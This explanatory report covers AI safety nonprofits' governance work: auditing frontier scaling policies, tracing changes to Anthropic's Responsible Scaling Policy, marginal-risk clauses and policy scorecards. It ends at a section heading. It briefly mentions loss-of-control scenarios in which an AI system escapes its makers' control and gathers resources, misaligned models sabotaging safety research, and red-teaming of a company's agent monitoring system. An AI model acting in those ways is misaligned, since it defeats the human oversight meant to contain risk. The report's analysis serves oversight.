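# Technical governance work by AI safety organisations: auditing scaling policies, advising regulators and drafting safety standards

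## What technical governance teams do and the documents they work on

Technical governance is technical research and analysis that informs rules, oversight and agreements on artificial intelligence. Much of it happens at small nonprofit organisations. They focus mainly on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main concern is that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, roughly the same as in California law. It describes two possible causes. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to build a weapon of mass destruction. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes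 its makers' control and gathers resources for itself.

Governance work can be technical because laws and treaties often raise engineering questions. A law meant to cover only the very largest AI models, for example, needs a numerical threshold. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and a legal threshold in FLOP can easily cover far too many companies or none at all. In 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) forecast how many models would pass various thresholds in each year to 2028, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Similarly, if two countries agree to stop large training runs but don't trust each other, inspectors need a way to tell that a building full of AI chips is not training a model. A project published in July 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined one method, limiting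 the connections between the chips.

A lobbyist wants a particular vote and would have no use for a forecast that hurt the client's case, whereas the forecast of model counts is as useful to the law's opponents as to its drafters. Legal policy work is closer to technical governance, but it deals with different questions, such as which agency has the power to make a rule, how a statute should define its terms, and whether federal law overrides a state's. Alignment research is about how to build an AI system that does what its makers intend. A technical governance researcher can take it as given that nobody yet knows how to do that, and ask what the rules should be in the meantime.

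In practice, technical governance work is hard to separate from lobbying. According to MIRI's *Research* page, the institute is currently focused on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers, and its technical work is meant to answer questions that bear on that goal. Readers should know that the analysis supports a policy campaign. The term "technical governance" is also sometimes used outside advocacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* include a September 2024 paper called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

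### The organisations

MIRI spent most of its twenty-odd years on alignment research. In 2024 it turned to policy, announcing that alignment research, both its own and everyone else's, had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its Technical Governance Team comments on government drafts and bills and studies how countries could verify an agreement about AI chips. In November 2025 the team published a full example of such an agreement. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists four goals, including making sure that dangerous AI development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement on the need. MIRI is working towards a future where governments have jointly stopped the advance to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can go ahead without a risk of extinction.

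METR is a research nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It measures what AI models can do on their own, often before release. More recently, it has also acted as an outside reviewer of the risk reports that companies write about themselves. Its *Updates* include two reviews of Anthropic's reports, published in March and May 2026. METR wants rules that require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to restrict a model when no milder measure would contain the danger.

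GovAI, founded ten years ago and now based in London, publishes research papers and trains people for jobs in the field. Its researchers also give companies feedback on their safety policies, and its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. GovAI's stated mission is to help decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI. It envisions a future where useful systems arrive quickly and spread widely while governments protect the public from the harms.

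These three views explain much of the teams' later disagreement. If tests can detect danger in time, a document that ties a company's decisions to tests is worth improving. MIRI doubts that tests can do this. Its researchers hold that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more.

Three other organisations appear often in this area. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies' risk management. Its main work on this subject is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers twelve companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, writes policy reports, including Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), which is about models that companies use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites that report.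 The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and also publishes a report card on the companies, most recently the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### The scaling policy

Most of this work starts from one of two kinds of document. The first is the scaling policy, a company's published account of how it will manage catastrophic risk as its models grow more capable. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework, but this report calls them all scaling policies. The core of each policy is a set of if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified capability, the company will put specified safeguards in place before it continues work or release.

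METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve existing policies, most of which have the same basic structure.

A scaling policy begins with risk domains, the kinds of harm that the company undertakes to watch for. Most companies list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found, but the lists vary. In December 2025 Meta covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation and misalignment, which is a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Cohere listed malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are worth addressing but fit poorly in a document about catastrophic risk.

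Within each domain the company sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have working safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Nine of the twelve policies had thresholds of this kind.

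Companies use capability evaluations to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model can look safe only because testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. Bringing out that ability is called elicitation, and only seven of the twelve companies expressed an intention to do it.

There are two kinds of safeguard. One protects the model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model, because whoever steals the file can run the model without restrictions. The other governs use by training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for abuse and limiting who gets access. Eleven of the twelve companies had commitments on protecting weights, and all twelve had commitments on governing use. Nine had committed to stopping release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight to stopping development. For some companies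 stopping means only a pause, while for others it includes deleting the weights.

Last, a safety policy needs people with the authority to make decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how each harm could happen. Anthropic's first policy required board approval for any change, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. All twelve companies addressed accountability to some extent, but the Future of Life Institute complained in July 2026 that even the fuller recent policies sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

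Following a single commitment through makes it easier to see how the parts fit together. The threshold in this example is CBRN-3, from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model reaches it if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. The response comes from an illustration that ARC Evals gave in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which is the clearest published version of the logic.

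In an uplift trial, the company gives one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, sets both the same planning task, and has experts grade the results. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly in this way, and also checked whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. If the group with the model scores twice as high, someone at the company has to judge whether that counts as significant help, because the wording gives no number. A company with a product to ship has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

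Suppose the answer is yes. The developer must now be able to show two things:

a) no user, inside the company or outside it, can get the model's help with a bioweapon;

b) security is good enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights or get round the restrictions some other way.

If both hold, the release goes ahead. If (a) fails, the company may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If (b) fails, the company must secure the model's weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with that capability until its security is adequate. The same test result can therefore lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the state of the safeguards at the time.

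In its original design for scaling policies, ARC Evals suggested an exception that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed that its competitors' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Whether any company would admit this is open to question.

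### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023, the date given in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. ARC Evals published its general account of such policies a week later, although Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the idea and thanked it for help with the evaluations.

Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet of practical use, and the company's own models at the time appeared to be at this level. Level 3 was for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic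 had not yet written level 4 but promised to do so before it reached level 3.

Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert attackers found any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk in it, and pointed out that this goes further than promising to have experts attack it. A company could keep the weaker promise whatever the experts found, so the difference is worth keeping in mind when reading any later policy. Anthropic also promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever it fell behind on the safety measures for that level, a promise it has since revised.

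ARC Evals edited its page on the idea within a month because readers worried that it was offering company policies as a substitute for regulation. In the edited text, ARC Evals wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but hoped that companies' experience with them would give regulators tested procedures to start from and people to hire.

Governments then took up the idea of safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that had not already published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set out which severe risks the company would consider intolerable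 and how it would keep risks below that level. If safeguards could not do this, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The agreement gave no one the power to enforce it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, welcomed the agreement in the government's press release.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six had published nothing, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices. The number was still twelve in September 2026, according to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026).

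Companies revise their scaling policies. Zhu found that seven of the twelve companies had issued at least two labelled versions; Anthropic had issued nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. Quotations from a scaling policy should therefore include its version and date.

Some places now require large developers to have a scaling policy or some equivalent, though companies can still choose much of what goes into it. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. In the EU, a company that signs the code of practice agrees to maintain such a framework, and can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

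### The request for comment

The second document comes from the other side. A request for comment is a government's public invitation to respond to a draft or to a set of questions. (When there is no draft, only questions, American agencies tend to call it a request for information.) In the United States the issuers are mostly federal agencies, and METR's record shows the range. It has answered:

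- the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in June 2023, on how to hold AI developers accountable;
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in June 2024, on a draft risk profile for generative AI;
- the US AI Safety Institute, then a part of NIST, in September 2024, on draft guidance about misuse of powerful models;
- the Bureau of Industry and Security, in October 2024, on a proposed rule that would make developers report to the government;
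- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in March 2025, on its AI Action Plan.

MIRI's team responded to the middle three. On the draft misuse guidance, METR asked for more about elicitation and robust safeguards, while MIRI asked the institute to stress how uncertain capability evaluations are and to use less optimistic language. Both comments are sensible, and the difference may reflect what each team expects from future AI.

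After the deadline, the agency's staff read the replies, usually publish them, and revise the draft or drop it. Whether the agency must respond to the comments depends on the type of document. For most binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consider relevant comments and explain the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. The agency may still adopt a proposal that most comments oppose, provided it addresses the substance of what they raise. For voluntary guidance or a request that only gathers information, it normally has no duty to answer. Of the five requests above, only the one from the Bureau of Industry and Security concerned a binding rule, so most of this work has relied on persuasion. The European Commission and British government departments run public consultations and calls for evidence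 for similar purposes, and British courts can overturn a decision if the consultation behind it was unfair.

### Staff and money

The teams are small compared with the companies they study. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, up from around 30 a year earlier. Its research team grew from 11 to 17. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double what it spent in 2024, and about 60% went on people. The funders it names are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many donors on giving platforms.

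METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about six times GovAI's spending for 2025, though commitments can cover several years. It received an earlier grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Its individual projects can still be small. In March 2026 METR described how one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

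MIRI extends its team with a research fellowship, and at least two of its 2026 publications are fellows' projects. GovAI runs a much larger fellowship programme, which offers three-month placements and received 18,000 applications in 2025. About 60% of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after they finish. These include jobs in government, at think tanks, and at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The alumni's former colleagues comment on the policies of those two companies.

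## Reading a scaling policy for what it commits the company to

A scaling policy mixes promises with hopes and background, often in a single paragraph, and anyone who wants to comment on it has to separate them first. The reader begins by copying out every sentence that contains a duty, usually marked by "will", "must", "require" or "commit". Sentences with "aim", "strive", "expect" or "may" also belong on the list, since companies often put their most ambitious plans there, and so do footnotes. In May 2025 Anthropic changed one footnote in its policy, and its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

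For each sentence the reader notes five things:

a) the trigger, meaning the event that brings the duty into force;

b) the action the company must take;

c) who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the action is enough;

d) the deadline;

e) the exceptions, which may be many pages away from the promise.

The reader then sorts the policy's statements into firm duties, intentions and descriptions. One way to do this is to try writing down what a breach of each would look like. "Anthropic published no Risk Report between January and September" is easy to write and check, so the statement it would breach is a firm duty. Nobody can describe a breach of a promise to "strive to advance these recommendations" that clearly, so it is an intention. A remark that the total risk depends on several developers is a description, which no company can breach.

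The table applies this to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. A Risk Report is Anthropic's regular published assessment of how dangerous its models are. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

| Duty in version 3.4 | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Exceptions | Sorted as |
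|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Passage of time | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | Every 3–6 months | Redactions, which Anthropic must disclose | Firm duty |
| Give the unredacted report to "at least 200" employees | A finished report | Anthropic chooses the employees | None | None | Firm duty |
| Commission an outside check on procedure | Passage of time | Anthropic chooses the reviewer | "Approximately" once a year | Leaves out "substantive outcomes" | Firm duty |
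| Complete a full external review of a Risk Report | A "highly capable" model and significant redactions | Anthropic on the model; officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust on the redactions | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | None | Firm duty, rarely triggered |
| Delay development and release "as needed" | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and no rival is close | Anthropic | None | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Firm in form, hard to check |
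| "Strongly consider" pausing in other cases | None | Anthropic | None | None | Intention |

Small phrases determine how much of this an outsider can check. When Anthropic added its sentence on pausing in April 2026, it explained in the changelog that it "may consider pausing" even where no commitment requires it. A company that briefly considers a pause and rejects it has complied. The phrase "as appropriate" similarly leaves the decision to the company. A Risk Report must cover evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", so a report with no outside evaluations would still comply if Anthropic thought none were appropriate.

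A policy can also leave key words undefined. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the document as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That phrase doesn't give a numerical threshold or say who decides what is acceptable, so two honest people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic had kept its word.

A single sentence can contain both a firm duty and a free choice. If an employee's report of non-compliance turns out to be true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". Only the board can complain if it isn't told. The word "or" can also leave the company a choice. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what it described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, so in effect its duty is to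 report. It may loosen a safeguard that it described in March if it discloses this later, although it says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

The most misleading sentences in the policy are probably in the middle column of its main table. That column begins "We will" and lists what Anthropic plans to do at each capability threshold, such as logging all critical AI development activity and having AI search the logs for threats. According to a footnote, the column only summarises plans set out elsewhere. Many of those plans are goals in a separate Roadmap, and Anthropic writes that Roadmap goals "are not hard commitments". A reader who skipped the footnote would mistake several intentions for firm commitments.

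Two more provisions affect every row. Under the first, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it can remove a duty on the same day it announces the change. The second is a footnote stating that Anthropic meets laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 through separate compliance documents. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Anyone who wants to know what a regulator could enforce has to read the compliance document as well.

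### What happened to the promise to pause

In the first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause, with one narrow exception concerning rivals' behaviour. Williams and Freund record in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

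Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept what Anthropic called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", but greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. A careful reader would have reclassified the pause promise as conditional, because a single rival without equivalent protections could release Anthropic from it. Many readers missed the exception, which was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

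Version 2.2, in May 2025, kept both the promise and the exception. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic divided the old commitments into two lists: plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The recommendations now include the requirement for a strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and security at roughly the standard that the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4, which would protect a model's weights from theft by states.

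Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted in the same paragraph that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy because of a forecast.

Since March 2025 Anthropic's policy had included a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Crossing it would oblige Anthropic to write an affirmative case, an argument identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later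 version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination, so it had already done some of the work that the old threshold required. It also did not lower any of its existing protections.

Four smaller revisions followed, none of which restored the promise. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, which the company said had always been true. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research again, and narrowed the group of employees entitled to see a fully unredacted Risk Report from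 everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

### The appendix on competitors

Appendix A still contains a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections match theirs. In the appendix, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort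 to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at comparable cost, but it need not delay anything to do so.

Listing the triggers side by side shows that neither commitment to delay applies if two companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic gave this exact case as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The threshold now requires AI progress to run at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes progress ninefold, so two years' progress in one would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The threshold had an early test in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic published a document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging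 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model, and so whether it must get an external review, because the policy applies the term to a model, whereas the November determination was about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic's expectations of future models suggest that the duty will soon apply. The commitment to delay is easier to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". If he is right, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other situation would require strong evidence about the safety work of every such competitor,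 and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack enough information.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for that wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This gap between what the company does and what it recommends for everyone resembles the two lists in the policy. Neither commitment to delay appears to have required any of these steps, and an outsider could not have used the policy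 to demand them or to say when they should end.

### What the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and external review add

Anthropic presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and version 3.0 introduced two documents for this. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it couldn't reach it.

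A goal with a date, a comparison and a stated way to measure the result can be easier to check than the old promise to keep risk acceptable, which had none of these. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used the biological ones. Anthropic also judged its own success.

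In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it has crossed any threshold, and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risk. The report must cover every publicly released model and any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. It covers other internal models only if Anthropic determines that their risks significantly exceed those it has reported before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment, organised as eight numbered claims, one of which is that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. This layout helps critics, who can accept some claims, reject others and say how much of the conclusion depends on the ones they reject.

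If Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must describe those competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to seek regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough.

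External reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law requires. They comment publicly on its reasoning, its conclusions and whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic must obtain external review only when a model is highly capable and the report is significantly redacted. METR nevertheless reviewed Anthropic's reports in the spring of 2026, when neither organisation claimed that this threshold had been met. Anthropic does not have to follow reviewers' recommendations.

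### Does the new policy still bind Anthropic?

Critics answered no soon after the rewrite, and some still do. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the new policy in a list of complaints about Anthropic because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. The list appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

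Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI but were giving their own views, came to a milder conclusion. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a believable signal of danger that might have pushed governments to act, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They worry too that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. SaferAI has separately found policies weakening between versions. Williams and Freund became more favourable on closer reading, because they think Anthropic was never very likely to pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

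Williams and Freund's case depends on a choice among three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, but this would give it a reason to argue that its own contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option they favour. The list leaves out a limited promise, such as a fixed delay of some weeks with a public explanation whenever safeguards are late. This would burden Anthropic far less than an open-ended pause, and it closely resembles what Anthropic did in November. Williams and Freund also suggest other commitments Anthropic could have made with little burden, including minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

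Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise. He relies on the collective action problem, and argues that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Readers would then be falsely reassured. He also argues that the highest level of security, RAND's Level 5, isn't currently possible for anyone, and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

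The argument about incentives is the best of these, and the record since then gives it some support. In February, under the old rules, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, but declared that it had not. In November, under the new rules, it declared that a higher threshold had been met. But the later declaration came in a prospectus, just before the company sold shares to the public, and companies can be sued for leaving known risks out of a prospectus. Securities law may therefore deserve as much credit as the policy. Honesty is also easier under the new rules because declaring a threshold met has far fewer consequences.

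The argument about Level 5, that a company can't be blamed for failing to promise the impossible, is weaker as a defence of this particular change, because the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was Level 4. Williams and Freund also reply that a company that sees regulation as the answer ought to push harder for it. Amodei's November essay goes some way towards this by outlining a federal law that includes speed limits on self-improving AI.

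None of this answers Calvin's charge, and it isn't really meant to. Karnofsky argues that promising to stop unilaterally was a mistake, and he acknowledges that moving away from that promise was the biggest change in version 3.0. The critics point out that the promise is gone, and both can be right. The policy still requires Anthropic to publish reports, maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and protect employees who report breaches. But in the most likely circumstances it no longer requires Anthropic to stop if it can't show that a model is safe, the issue that mattered most to readers of the first version.

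Outside the policy, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By the method above, this assurance is a duty with an unusually strong action but almost no trigger, because nobody outside the company can observe what its leaders believe. Thezvi similarly objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would notice if he were wrong.

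### Measuring risk against rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, have policies that take account of competitors. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is much looser. It presents certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company may adopt its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones. Under that wording, Google DeepMind could hold back a safeguard without confirming anything or telling anyone,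 while OpenAI would breach its framework if it made a change without announcing it. Either company may have changed its clause since then.

All of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one company's system adds to what others already create. The idea is reasonable for a single decision. If a would-be attacker can already download an unprotected model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company protects very few people by withholding the explanation.

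This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose five companies each contribute 0.2 percentage points to a yearly chance of catastrophe, for a total of 1%. (The numbers are invented.) Each company's rule lets it relax its safeguards if this adds no more than half a point to the existing total. One company ignores its rule and adds two points, which takes the total to 3%. The other four then relax in turn, by half a point each, and the total reaches 5%. All four have followed their rules, and the risk is five times what it was. The first company can now cite the others' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own again. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI can keep weakening its safeguards as the other developer does, as long as it stays slightly more protective.

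Marginal risk is also a much stronger argument about misuse than about loss of control. An attacker will go to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's carelessness reduces the value of another's care. But poor monitoring at one company doesn't make a misaligned model that sabotages safety research at another any less dangerous. The clauses described here don't make this distinction, and a team commenting on them could reasonably ask for it.

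The reply is that a lone pause might achieve very little. In the example, if one of the four careful companies stops when the total risk is 3%, the risk falls to 2.8%. If that company's research and the standard it set would have reduced its rivals' risk by more than 0.2 points, stopping makes the world slightly more dangerous. Whether a lone pause helps therefore depends largely on how much good a careful company does by staying at the frontier. Nobody has measured this, and the most confident estimates tend to come from people who work at such companies.

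The reply also assumes that competitors would ignore the pause, but Amodei's account of why Anthropic exists suggests that they might not. He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies become much more interested in it. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A pause is a much bigger sacrifice than hosting evaluators, so rivals would be slower to copy it. But if they copy good practices as readily as Amodei says, a company deciding whether to pause alone should allow for some chance that others would soon join it.

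## Scoring and comparing policies across companies

Regulators and investors want to know what each company has promised and how its promises compare with other companies'. Comparing them requires putting the same questions to every policy and recording the answers in a common form. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does this for all twelve published scaling policies and is probably the most detailed comparison of them.

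To build a scorecard, graders choose an ideal to measure against, turn it into criteria, and weight the criteria. They then score each policy using quotations as evidence, let the companies respond, and publish the reasoning.

### How SaferAI built its scorecard

For its ideal, SaferAI used a framework that its own staff had adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It divided this into 65 criteria in four groups, which it calls dimensions:

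- risk identification, or how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk the company will accept and which thresholds follow from that;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the checks that they work;
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each of the four dimensions counts for 25% of the total score. Within each dimension, SaferAI weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance, and the weights vary a good deal. For example, covering the known risks counts for 5% of the total, while a commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25%.

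Each criterion has a checklist, and graders choose from seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Zero means that the policy doesn't mention the matter, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and for each of the 780 scores it recorded its reasoning, any supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

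SaferAI's 2024 ratings also gave credit for research papers and for the reports that companies publish with new models. SaferAI stopped doing this partly because large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once.

Letting companies respond is the scoring step that gets the least attention. Before a score is public, a company can point to a passage the graders missed or correct a misreading. The process SaferAI describes goes from internal review to publication, so companies have to reply afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the other main scorecard, sends companies a questionnaire before its reviewers grade them.

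### One criterion, from quotation to score

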